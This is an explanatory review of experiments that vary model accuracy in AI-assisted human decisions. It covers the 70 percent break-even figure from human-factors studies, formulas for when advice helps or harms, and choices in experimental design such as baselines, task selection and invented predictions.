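# Experiments that vary model accuracy in AI-assisted human decisions

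## What the experiments ask and the 70 percent figure behind them

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person sees a computer model's prediction before making a decision, as when a judge reads a defendant's risk score. Both the model and the person make mistakes, and the person also has to decide when to believe the prediction. Since about 2019, researchers have run experiments that give people predictions from models of differing accuracy. They record how often people follow the predictions and, in many studies, whether people decide better with the predictions than without them.

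Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, recruited online workers and showed them profiles of people who had been on a speed date. Each profile gave the person's age, gender, race and field of study. It also showed how much weight the person put on six qualities in a partner, such as sincerity and shared interests, and how the person scored the date on each quality out of ten. The worker predicted whether the person wanted to see the date again, then saw the model's yes-or-no prediction and could keep or change the first answer. Each worker did this forty times. The profiles came from real speed daters who had recorded their choices, so on every trial the researchers could check the worker's first answer, the model's prediction and the worker's final answer against those choices.

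Unaided accuracy is the share of cases people get right without seeing the model's prediction. Model accuracy is the share the model gets right, and team accuracy is the share people get right after seeing the prediction. Suppose someone judges 100 profiles and gets 60 right, while the model gets 80 right and its mistakes are independent of the person's. Both are right on 48 profiles and both are wrong on 8. Only the person is right on 12, and only the model is right on 32. If the person switches to the model's answer in half of the disagreements, no matter who is right, they lose 6 right answers and correct 16 wrong ones. They finish with 70 right, compared with 60 working alone and 80 if they had copied the model every time.

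With weaker models the same habit turns out differently:

| Model accuracy | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 16 | 70% |
| 60% | 12 | 12 | 60% |
| 50% | 15 | 10 | 55% |

Break-even accuracy, 60 percent in this example, is the model accuracy at which team accuracy equals unaided accuracy. Advice from a less accurate model does harm. Complementarity is team accuracy higher than both unaided accuracy and model accuracy. To achieve this with the 80 percent model, the person would have to tell good advice from bad. For example, keeping 10 of those 12 right answers and taking 26 of the model's 32 would give a total of 84. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) defines complementarity slightly differently, as human involvement improving on the AI system alone. The two definitions agree whenever the model is more accurate than the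 unaided person.

In the table, a model helps whenever it is more accurate than the person, but only because this imaginary person accepts right and wrong advice equally often and loses no accuracy by stopping to consider it. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) works through a case where considering the advice does lower accuracy. The user gets 60 percent right alone, and the aid gets 70 percent right. The user considers the advice and accepts it half the time. Otherwise, the user has to solve the problem in the time that remains, and accuracy drops to 40 percent. Overall accuracy is half of 70 plus half of 40, or 55 percent, which is five points lower than the user would get without the aid.

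An AI that is slightly less accurate than people can also improve their decisions. In an experiment with 110 participants, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) paired one group with an AI that was right 55 percent of the time. These people averaged 57 percent before advice and 78 percent after it, which is complementarity by a wide margin. So the break-even accuracy can lie above or below what people manage alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) writes team accuracy as a sum of the same parts as the example above, and two of the terms are the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice. A formula can turn those rates into a break-even accuracy once someone has measured them.

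### The older finding

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had estimated the break-even point well before the speed-dating experiment. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon published a synthesis of the literature on imperfect "diagnostic automation". *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes this as automation that analyses raw information and infers the state of the world from it. A typical example is an alarm that sounds when a gauge leaves its safe range. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) lists the synthesis under its working title, "Is There a Magic Number 7 (to the Minus 1)?"

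The most useful account of the method comes from Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool for predicting aircraft conflicts was accurate enough to show to more controllers. Wickens and Dixon admitted a study only if it met four conditions:

- The operator could see all the raw data that the aid used.
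- The experiment compared an imperfect aid with no aid at all.
- The published report allowed a calculation of the aid's reliability, meaning the percentage of events it classified correctly (in other words, its model accuracy).
- The operators had met the aid's errors in training, or at least knew that it made some.

This left 35 comparisons, which came from 20 studies by Wickens and Dixon's count, or 16 by Rein and colleagues' count. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid than without it, -1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. A few comparisons from studies with several reliability levels got 2 or -2. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores against reliability. The line crossed zero at 70 percent reliability, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77 percent. Above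 that point an aid was more likely to help than to hurt, and below it the reverse.

What an aid below the line does to people is easiest to see in one of the group's flight simulations. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone. The pilots steered to targets and reported on them, searched the ground for other, camouflaged targets, and kept an eye on a set of gauges for system failures. One group watched the gauges unaided. Others had an auditory alert that was perfect, or one that was 60 percent reliable and erred mostly by false alarms, or one that was 60 percent reliable and erred mostly by missing failures. When a failure came during a quiet stretch, every group caught all of them. When it came while the pilot was busy inspecting a target, the results spread out:

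| Alert | Failures detected under high workload |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Perfect | 100% |
| 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | 42% |
| 60% reliable, mostly misses | 58% |

A bad alarm could be much worse than no alarm, even though everyone could see the gauges. Eye tracking explains part of the difference. Busy pilots with the perfect alert looked at the gauges 4.5 seconds after it sounded. Those with the false-alarm-prone alert took 16 seconds to look, then spent several more seconds checking whether the alarm was genuine. Each failure lasted only 30 seconds. The pilots had learned to discount the alarm, so they responded slowly even when it was right.

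In a separate study of cockpit alerts, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) place the threshold slightly higher, at around 75 percent. They add that people may keep depending on an aid below that threshold even when they would do better to ignore it. They take the figure from earlier work, including the 2007 synthesis. Their own experiment could not have produced it, because every alert they tested was 75 percent reliable. The difference between 70 and 75 percent matters little, since both values fall within the synthesis's confidence interval.

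Rein and colleagues rechecked the 70 percent figure using effect sizes instead of significance scores, which depend heavily on how many people a study tested. They dropped studies that lacked a proper unaided comparison and added three others, leaving 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line crossed zero at 65 percent, close to the original, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent, and reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in benefit. They also noticed that only two of the 12 studies showed harm, both of them flight simulations from the same research group with very similar tasks. "About 70 percent" is a fair summary of where the line fell, but the crossover depends on those two studies. Without them, all the results lie at or above zero.

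### Why the figure might not carry over

The old and new experiments both show people the raw information as well as the advice, and both include an unaided result for comparison. But the people in them are doing rather different things.

Many participants in the older experiments had a second task. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots held a cursor on target with a joystick while up to four aircraft moved across a small traffic display in the corner of the screen. A good alert frees attention for the other task. Schuler points out that monitoring an imperfect aid is an extra task, so a poor alert takes up attention instead. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students whose alarm often sounded falsely did worse at the joystick task than unaided students, even while the alarm was silent, apparently because they no longer trusted that silence meant nothing was wrong. The worker reading a speed-dating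 profile has one case on the screen and no second task for bad advice to disrupt.

The data that Rein and colleagues tabulate suggest that this matters. In 19 of their 34 comparisons, the aided task was the participants' only task, in settings such as baggage screening, driving and visual search. All 19 favoured the aid, including two with an aid that was right only 67 percent of the time. All nine negative results came from the two flight simulations, where participants had several tasks at once. None of the single-task comparisons included an aid below 67 percent, and the aids at 60 and 64 percent appear only in the flight simulations, so the fitted line cannot separate the effect of low reliability from that of heavy workload. These comparisons therefore cannot show whether the break-even point for a single task is closer to 65 percent or 50.

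How accurate people are without help also matters. A pilot who looks carefully can tell whether a gauge is in its safe range, which is why unaided pilots caught 92 percent of failures even when busy. A speed-dating profile does not contain the answer in this way. Of the 1,994 people in the first experiment by Yin and colleagues, only 68 were at least as accurate over the first twenty profiles as a model that got 80 percent of them right. An alert that is right 60 percent of the time can seldom help someone who is nearly always right, but it can often mislead them. Someone whose own guesses are right 55 or 60 percent of the time is about as accurate as the alert, so the harm, if there is any, should be smaller.

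The two kinds of study also measure success differently. The older comparisons include response times and performance on the other task as well as accuracy, so an aid could be rated harmful because it slowed people down. The newer experiments measure team accuracy, which ignores speed. Given these differences, 70 percent is only a reasonable first guess for the newer experiments, and it has to be checked against their own data.

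### The machine learning studies

The newer line of work did not start out as a test of the older one, and Yin and colleagues do not cite the 2007 synthesis. They were worried about people who are given a ready-made model they cannot inspect, along with a single figure for its accuracy on held-out data, meaning data set aside from its training. That figure may be wrong for the cases the model is used on, which may look quite different from the held-out data. Yin and colleagues wanted to know whether people follow a model more when its stated accuracy is higher, and whether they still do after seeing how it performs. They therefore mainly measured how often people followed the model. Later studies examined whether the advice improved people's decisions.

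This let experimenters vary stated accuracy, the figure people are told, separately from observed accuracy, the model's record on the cases people see. Older experiments had mostly left stated accuracy vague. Wickens and colleagues told their pilots only that the alert was "perfectly reliable" or "not perfectly reliable", and which kind of error to expect. Yin and colleagues told some workers nothing about the model's accuracy and told others it was 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent, while everyone saw identical predictions.

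Two months after the speed-dating paper appeared, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, varied both a classifier's accuracy and the fidelity of its explanations, meaning how faithfully they reflect what the classifier relied on. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, studied confidence scores together with the other two kinds of accuracy information. A confidence score is the model's estimate of the chance that one particular prediction is right. Wickens and Colcombe had earlier tested a rough form of this idea in a cockpit alert. One version had a middle level, signalled by an amber border or a voice saying "traffic traffic", for aircraft too close to the dividing line to classify.

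A high stated accuracy may lead people to accept both right and wrong advice more often. In the 100-profile example, that makes a good model more helpful and a bad one more harmful, but the break-even accuracy stays at 60 percent. A confidence score or an explanation might instead help people accept advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The break-even accuracy would then fall, and a model less accurate than the person using it could still be useful.

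## Calculating the break-even accuracy to expect

An experimenter can estimate the break-even accuracy before recruiting anyone by guessing how accurate people are alone and how readily they switch when the model disagrees with them. The simplest case is a two-option task like the speed-dating one, where people answer first and may switch after seeing the prediction. Let h be unaided accuracy and a be model accuracy. With two options, whenever the person and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose that people keep any answer the model agrees with, and that their errors are independent of the model's.

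Only the person is right in h(1 − a) of cases, and only the model is right in (1 − h)a. If people switch in a share s of disagreements, no matter who is right, then:

change in accuracy = s(1 − h)a − s·h(1 − a) = s(a − h)

The 100-profile example had h = 0.6 and s = 0.5. For any s above zero, the change is positive when a is greater than h and negative when a is smaller, so break-even is at a = h. The switch rate s affects only the size of the gain or loss. People who cannot tell good advice from bad do best by always following a model more accurate than themselves and never following a less accurate one.

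This result holds even if the person's and the model's errors are not independent. If the person and the model tend to fail on the same cases, both kinds of disagreement become rarer by the same amount, and the difference between their rates is still a − h.

### Separate switch rates for right and wrong advice

People may find right advice more convincing than wrong advice. Let s₁ be the switch rate when the model is right and the person is wrong, and s₀ the rate when the model is wrong and the person is right. The change in accuracy is now s₁(1 − h)a − s₀h(1 − a), which is zero when:

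break-even accuracy = s₀h / (s₁(1 − h) + s₀h)

Expressed as odds, the break-even accuracy is the person's own odds of being right, h/(1 − h), multiplied by s₀/s₁. Only the ratio of the two switching rates matters, so people who switch in 40 and 20 percent of cases have the same break-even accuracy as people who switch in 10 and 5 percent.

| Switch rates | Break-even if h = 55% | Break-even if h = 65% | Break-even if h = 90% |
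|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 55% | 65% | 90% |
| Twice as high for right advice | 38% | 48% | 82% |
| Half as high for right advice | 71% | 79% | 95% |

Break-even accuracy varies so much with unaided accuracy that no single figure could hold for every task. The older break-even figure of 70 percent could still apply to people who get 65 percent right alone, but only if they accept wrong advice about a quarter more readily than right advice.

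The break-even accuracy of 48 percent in the table is below the 50 percent expected from a coin toss on a two-option task, so people with these switch rates would gain even from advice chosen by coin toss. They would gain because disagreement makes them reconsider their answers, which corrects more errors than it introduces. An experiment can check for this by asking some participants to reconsider without any advice.

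Measured rates suggest that people adopt correct advice more often than incorrect advice, but less than twice as often. Across ten datasets, *Beyond AI advice* found that people adopted correct opposing advice 34 percent of the time and incorrect opposing advice 20 percent of the time. With h = 65 percent, those rates put the break-even accuracy at 52 percent. But the AIs in these datasets were right 77 percent of the time on average, and people may respond differently to advice from a much less accurate AI. The formula depends on the switch rates near the break-even point, which are the hardest to guess in advance.

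Shared errors also matter when the two rates differ. Let c be the amount by which the share of cases that both the person and the model get right exceeds ha, its value under independence. The numerator then becomes s₀h + c(s₁ − s₀). If people accept right advice more often than wrong advice, shared errors raise the break-even accuracy because they leave fewer disagreements in which advice can help. The averages in *Beyond AI advice* imply a c of about 0.03, which would raise the break-even accuracy from 52 to 54 percent.

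### Agreement before any switching

The chance that the person and the model agree before anyone switches is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong:

initial agreement = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)

If people who get 65 percent right alone ignore the model, the expected agreement fraction (the share of final decisions that match the model's prediction) is 53 percent with a model that is right 60 percent of the time, 59 percent with an 80 percent model and 62 percent with a 90 percent model. A nine-point rise between the weakest and strongest of these models is therefore no evidence that people follow the better model more.

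The agreement fraction is also a poor guide to team accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on loan decisions in which the AI was right on 8 of 12 loans. Someone who agreed with this AI on 8 loans could be right on all 12, if they overruled only its four mistakes, or on only 4, if they accepted all four mistakes and overruled it four times when it was right.

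*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance only over the cases where the person and the AI disagree. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and divides their shortfall into two parts. One part comes from switching too often or too rarely overall, and concerns the general level of s₁ and s₀. The other comes from switching on the wrong cases, and concerns how far apart s₁ and s₀ are.

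### What the formula leaves out

When a task has more than two options, the person and the model can disagree and both be wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) used logic questions from the US law school admission test, each with five answers. Switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy, so the break-even formula still works as long as s₀ counts only people who were right at first. The formula also assumes that people either keep their answer or take the model's, but with five options they may move to a third. The agreement formula needs correcting, because two wrong answers no longer have to match. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the four wrong options, initial agreement with the 80 percent model falls from 59 to 54 percent.

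Participants in the same study also estimated the number of beans in a jar. The break-even arithmetic does not apply to that task, because advice that is much too low can still improve an estimate that was even lower.

A second omission is effort. People who expect advice may try less hard before it arrives. Suppose this lowers the accuracy of their first answers from h to g. With a single switch rate, team accuracy is g + s(a − g), which equals the original h when:

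break-even accuracy = g + (h − g)/s

If expecting advice makes people put in less effort, so that the accuracy of their first answers falls from 65 to 60 percent, and they switch to the advice in half of disagreements, the break-even accuracy is 70 percent. If they switch in only a quarter, it is 80 percent, because they lose the same accuracy by expecting the advice but then mostly ignore it when they disagree. The 2013 example in the previous section, where considering the advice lowered accuracy, also has a break-even accuracy of 80 percent.

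Losses of that size may be unusual in simple tasks. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true. Participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, but this only slightly affected the quality of their own judgement.

The formula also assumes that people answer before they see the advice. When the advice appears alongside the question, people have no first answer to switch from, and the experimenter has to take h from a separate group. Bo and colleagues warn that people also have less reason to engage with the question in this format, which can make over-reliance look artificially high. *Beyond AI advice* used four datasets, out of ten, in which different people worked with and without the AI, and it estimated their switch rates by comparing the two groups' answers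 to each case.

### When the person and the AI share evidence

The formula takes the switch rates as given. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, instead derive people's decisions from the evidence available to them and to the AI. Their earlier 2026 paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, sets out the basic idea. Advice can give a person information they lack, but the person may combine it badly with what they already know. Team accuracy falls below unaided accuracy when the loss from combining it badly is larger than the gain from the new information.

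The mistake they study is double-counting. Suppose a doctor examines a patient and reads a blood test, then sees an AI prediction that rests largely on the same test. If the doctor treats the prediction as independent evidence, they count the test twice. If the test is misleading, it can then outweigh examination findings that pointed to the correct conclusion.

In the theory, evidence comes as separate cues, each a noisy hint about the right answer. The person has some of these cues and the AI has some. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Each side adds up its cues into a score (a log-likelihood ratio) that is positive for one answer, negative for the other, and further from zero when the evidence is stronger. Each side's capability, T, is the number of its cues multiplied by how informative each one is. Its accuracy when working alone is Φ(√(T/2)),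 where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

The person chooses an answer by combining the two scores. Someone who corrects fully for the overlap, and otherwise takes the AI's evidence at face value, is never less accurate than the better of the two sides alone. Someone who neglects the overlap completely uses a simpler rule:

combined score = own score + β × AI's score

Here β is the trust weight. At β = 1 the person takes the AI's evidence at face value, and at β = 0.5 they discount it by half. Two thresholds follow for the AI's capability, as multiples of the person's:

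lower threshold = 1 − 2(1 − λ)/β

upper threshold = (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ)

The lower threshold is the break-even point, below which people do better without the AI. Between the two thresholds, people with the AI do better than either people or the AI alone, which is called complementarity. Above the upper threshold, the AI alone does best, although people still do better with its advice than without it. If the lower threshold is zero or negative, any AI that is better than chance helps.

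To turn a threshold into a percentage, take unaided accuracy of 65 percent, an overlap of 0.9 and full trust. Φ(0.385) is 0.65, so the person's capability is 2 × 0.385², or 0.297. The lower threshold is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, which means that the AI needs a capability of 0.238. Its accuracy is then Φ(√0.119), or about 63.5 percent. The same conversion gives the other thresholds in this table, along with the most accuracy that a weak AI could cost the person:

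| Overlap | Trust weight | Break-even accuracy | AI alone best above | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None (any AI better than chance helps) | 67.7% | None |
| 0.5 | 1 | None (any AI better than chance helps) | 68.8% | None |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 58.8% | 69.3% | 0.3 points |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 61.7% | 65.4% | 0.1 points |
| 0.9 | 1 | 63.5% | 65.5% | 0.6 points |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 64.0% | 65.6% | 1.2 points |

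With partial overlap, the break-even accuracy is always below unaided accuracy, because people in this theory weigh the strength of the evidence. They switch mostly when their own evidence is weak and the AI's is strong. Weak evidence is more often wrong, so they accept right advice more readily than wrong advice. Double-counting reduces this advantage but never reverses it. If an experiment finds a break-even accuracy above unaided accuracy, something else must be responsible, such as lost effort or unusually persuasive wrong advice.

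The possible losses are also very small. At an overlap of 0.9 and full trust, the most harmful AI is right about 58 percent of the time and lowers the person's accuracy from 65 to 64.4 percent. An experiment would need about 100,000 decisions in each of two separate groups to detect a difference of 0.6 percentage points with the usual 80 percent power. A typical study could easily miss this harm and report that a weak model made no difference.

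High overlap also limits how accurate the AI can be, since it cannot share more cues than the person has. If the person is right 65 percent of the time and the overlap is 0.9, the AI can be right at most 65.8 percent of the time. An AI that is right 80 percent of the time could have an overlap of no more than 0.21 with the same person. Double-counting is therefore a danger mainly when the AI is less accurate than its user or about as accurate.

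Overlap is hard to observe directly. In the speed-dating task, the worker and the model read the same profile, but their overlap can still be incomplete because cues include patterns learned from earlier cases. How often the person's initial answer matches the AI's gives a rough estimate of overlap. At the 63.5 percent threshold, they would agree on about four cases in five if the overlap were 0.9, compared with 54 percent if their errors were independent.

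Kong and colleagues assume that the AI's message conveys how strong its evidence is, as a probability would, but workers in the speed-dating experiment see only a yes or a no. They cannot give more weight to the stronger predictions, so they lose part of what makes advice from a weak AI useful in the theory.

Some evidence suggests that people neglect overlap. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists treated the predictions as independent of their own information and gave them too little weight. Complete neglect is probably too strong an assumption in general, and Kong and colleagues reject it in their estimates from ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with language models.

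### Why lower trust can protect people

In the table, lower trust reduces both the break-even accuracy and the largest possible loss. When a weak AI has a high overlap with the person, its score contains a little new evidence and a lot that the person has already counted. Trusting the AI less means discounting the whole score, which shrinks the double-counted part but doesn't correct the person's misunderstanding.

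The right discount on the AI's score can cancel the mistake of ignoring overlap. At the 63.5 percent threshold, someone who understood the overlap perfectly would give the AI's score about 36 percent as much weight as their own, so a person who ignores overlap but happens to have a trust weight of 0.36 makes the same decisions. If the trust weight is 0.2 or lower, an AI with an overlap of 0.9 cannot do harm at any accuracy above chance.

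Overconfidence in one's own evidence has the same effect here as distrust of the AI. The final answer depends only on whether the combined score is positive or negative, so doubling the weight on one's own evidence is the same as halving the weight on the AI's. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people responded too little to the AI almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own information. That overconfidence would partly protect them from a weak, redundant AI even if they trusted it fully.

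Caution also lowers the break-even accuracy in the switching formula, without any double-counting. *Beyond AI advice* uses signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people tell right advice from wrong and how readily they accept advice. In this model, right advice is somewhat more convincing on average, and people switch when opposing advice is convincing enough to pass a cutoff. The average switching rates of 34 percent for right advice and 20 percent for wrong advice imply that people tell the two apart poorly and are cautious, with a high cutoff. With the same ability and a neutral cutoff, the rates would be about 58 and 42 percent. The ratio between them would fall from 1.7 to 1.4, and the break-even accuracy for people who get 65 percent right alone would rise from 52 to 57 percent.

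When the model is right 55 percent of the time, the cautious group gains 0.7 points and the neutral group loses 0.9. When it is right 80 percent of the time, the cautious group gains only 6.9 points, while the neutral group gains 11.

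## Choosing the task and setting the model's accuracy

Whether a model helps depends partly on how accurate people are without it, which depends largely on the task. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 80 papers and concluded that researchers tend to choose tasks for which a dataset already exists. Eight of the papers used tasks about reoffending, four about income, three about deception and two about speed dating. In each of these tasks, people usually choose between two answers.

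| Task | Chance level | Typical unaided accuracy | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 50% | 63–65%, after practice | 1994 US census data |
| Deception | 50% | 51–55% | Texts whose writers are known to have lied or told the truth |
| Speed dating | 50% | Below 80% for nearly everyone | The daters' own records |
| Reoffending | 50% | About 60–65% | Arrests over the next two years |

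The income figures come from *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), where online workers got 20 practice cases and saw how often people with each attribute earned more than $50,000. The chance level is the score for a coin toss. Only about a quarter of the people in the census data earned more than $50,000, so on randomly drawn cases someone can beat chance by always answering "less", which is right about three-quarters of the time.

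The right answers also vary in quality. Arrest records miss undetected crimes. For speed dating, Yin and colleagues used whether one person wanted to see the other again, whereas *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) used whether the couple went on a second date, which depends on both people.

### Tasks near chance

When people do little better than chance, almost any competent model will help them. Zhang and colleagues compare their income task, where people were right 65 percent of the time and the AI 75 percent, with an earlier experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, where people were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. If people switch to the AI's answer in half of disagreements, whether or not it is right, the formula from the previous section predicts a gain of 5 points on the income task and 18 points on the hotel reviews. Even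 a model with 60 percent accuracy, well below the older threshold of 70 percent, would add 4.5 points on the reviews. A model would lower people's accuracy on the reviews only if it were right less than 51 percent of the time.

In tasks at the other extreme, such as recognising objects in photographs, the right answers come from human judgement. Lai and colleagues warn that any improvement on these tasks may only reflect crowd workers making fewer careless mistakes. A task on which people get 60 to 65 percent right is more useful for finding the break-even accuracy, because the experimenter can test models above and below it.

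Changing the task usually changes the model's accuracy, so a comparison between tasks cannot isolate the effect of model accuracy. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that AI predictions made people more accurate at predicting income but made no significant difference when they predicted reoffending. Models tend to be weaker at predicting reoffending. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) trained the same type of model on both tasks and got 76 percent accuracy on income and 62 percent on reoffending. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people were least accurate on a German credit dataset, where the AI was also relatively weak.

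### The unaided baseline

Researchers can measure unaided accuracy using either a separate group that never sees the model or each participant's first answer, given before the prediction appears. Lai and colleagues list only seven papers in which people answered first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a newer review, found this two-step format in 20 of 22 studies. It covers only studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and several of those measures require a first answer, so its count probably overstates how common the format is in the field.

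Recording people's first answers, before they see the model's, makes an experiment much more sensitive because it can compare the same person's first and final answers on the same case. Suppose people get 65 percent right alone, the model gets 75 percent right with independent errors, and people switch in half of disagreements. Detecting the resulting five-point gain with 80 percent power takes about 660 decisions if the experiment compares first and final answers, or about 1,400 decisions per group if it compares separate groups. Both figures treat decisions as independent, so real experiments need more. First answers also show how often people switch, which researchers can only infer indirectly from separate groups.

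But comparing first and final answers misses harm that happens before the advice arrives, such as the lost effort in the previous section's example. If the advice only brings people back to the accuracy they would have had without the model, this comparison would show a gain, while comparison with a separate unaided group would correctly show none. It also counts corrections that people would have made on a second look as gains from the advice. And asking for a first answer makes people think about the case before seeing the advice, which a real product may not do.

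An experiment can use both baselines. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), everyone first judged 20 cases alone. Most participants then worked with an AI, but 59 continued without one, which shows how much people change through practice or fatigue.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) used neither baseline. Participants judged whether statements were true with a lie detector's verdict already on the screen. This design can show whether people did better or worse than the detector, but not whether the detector helped them.

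### Setting the model's accuracy

Only eight of the papers that Lai and colleagues surveyed varied the quality of the model. One way to vary quality is to train several real models and show their predictions on the same cases. This keeps the difficulty of the cases constant and lets the experimenter tell participants each model's true accuracy.

The kind of error may still change. A weak model might make blunders that anyone would notice, or it might make the same mistakes as people. Blunders are easy to reject, which lowers the break-even accuracy, so a break-even figure found with one set of models may not hold for another. Accuracy can also be hard to control. Zhang and colleagues trained a second income model without marital status, the most important attribute, and its accuracy on test data fell only from 84 to 83 percent. This suited their experiment, because they wanted participants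 to have information the model lacked, but removing the attribute would be a poor way to create a weak model.

Another option is to keep the cases and predictions identical and change only the stated accuracy, as Yin and colleagues did. Any difference in behaviour must then come from the stated figure. However, at most one figure can be true of one model on one set of data, so some participants are given a false one. Participants who get feedback may also notice the mismatch, because a model that is really right 95 percent of the time makes four or more mistakes in twenty cases only about 2 percent of the time. This method shows how a stated figure affects switching, but it cannot locate the break-even accuracy by itself, because the model's real accuracy never changes.

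The accuracy figure given to participants can also be exactly true of the cases they see. In a lie-detection task, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) told participants that an AI had been right on one of the five sets they were judging, or 20 percent. This figure is more useful to them than accuracy on another dataset, but few users of a real system could know it.

### Choosing which predictions to show

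An experimenter can also take one real model and choose cases so that a set share of its predictions is right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) did this with visual reasoning puzzles, selecting ten for each type of AI support so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. This method uses real errors but changes which cases people see. The puzzles that the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets wrong may not be the ones that DCNet, the other model in the study, gets wrong, so a difference in results between two types of support could come from the puzzles.

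The same problem arises when the aim is to vary accuracy, because the cases a model gets wrong are often harder for people too. Suppose people alone get 70 percent right on the cases where the model is right, and 50 percent on those where it is wrong. If the experimenter selects cases to make the model 90 percent accurate, unaided accuracy is 68 percent, but if the target is 60 percent, it drops to 62. People who switch to the weaker model's answer in half of their disagreements with it would then get 61 percent right. The weaker model seems to lower accuracy by seven points if this result is compared with the 68 percent from the easier set, but it actually lowers it by one, so each set of cases needs its own unaided baseline.

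The way researchers select cases can change a model's accuracy even when they don't intend it to. Zhang and colleagues wanted enough cases on which their model was unsure, so they divided its confidence scores, which run from 50 to 100 percent, into five equal bands and drew eight cases from each (stratified sampling). The scores were well calibrated, so predictions should be right about 55 percent of the time in the 50–60 percent band, about 65 percent in the next, and so on up to 95 percent. The average is 75 percent, which is the accuracy that participants saw. The model was right 84 percent of the time on ordinary test data because confident predictions made up a larger share of the cases.

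Zhang and colleagues told participants how the model had done on their last ten practice cases, not that it was 84 percent accurate. Although the 84 percent figure was correct for the model, it would have misled participants about the experiment.

### Inventing the predictions

Experimenters can also make up the AI's output instead of using a model, a method called "Wizard of Oz". Lai and colleagues list 11 papers that did this, and Raees and Papangelis count seven simulated AIs among their 22 studies. This method lets experimenters choose any accuracy for any set of cases, so they can vary accuracy while keeping difficulty constant. They can also make the simulated errors independent of people's errors, as the simple break-even calculation assumes.

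It is difficult to make an invented model's errors believable. Loconte and colleagues invented a lie detector that was right either 54 or 89 percent of the time, and gave each verdict a random confidence level. To make a verdict wrong, they reversed it and kept its confidence level. High-confidence verdicts were therefore no more likely to be right than low-confidence ones, whereas a well-calibrated model is right more often when its confidence is higher. Participants could ignore the detector's confidence without making worse judgments. Lai and colleagues caution against using invented output unless researchers can justify it as a close enough approximation of a real model and state its limits. Using invented output also involves deceiving participants, and Loconte and colleagues told theirs afterwards that the detector was fictitious.

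When a participant sees only a few cases, the model's accuracy on those cases may differ greatly from the intended accuracy. Each person in this experiment judged ten statements. If each of the weak detector's verdicts had an independent 54 percent chance of being right, about a quarter of the participants who used it would see it get seven or more right. The analysis should therefore use the accuracy each person actually saw as well as the intended figure.

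The best compromise for estimating break-even accuracy is usually to train several real models, show participants the models' predictions on one fixed set of cases, and measure participants' unaided accuracy on the same cases. Invented predictions are a reasonable substitute when no suitable models exist, particularly if most of the errors are on cases that real models tend to get wrong.

### Participants, pay and number of cases

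Most participants are not experts. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, with an average of 309 per study. Sample sizes vary widely, and the important number is how many people are in each condition. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) had 240 participants in four groups of 60, while Zhang and colleagues' first experiment had 72 in eight groups of nine. Nine people making 40 decisions each give 360 decisions, too few to reliably detect even the five-point gain in the earlier example.

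*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed payment in 97 crowd studies. Of these, 83 reported base pay, 52 reported a bonus, usually for performance, and eight did not mention payment. The stakes are often small. Zhang and colleagues paid $3 plus 5 cents for each right answer, and deducted 2 cents for each wrong one. Over 40 cases, someone who improved from 65 to 75 percent right would earn an extra 28 cents.

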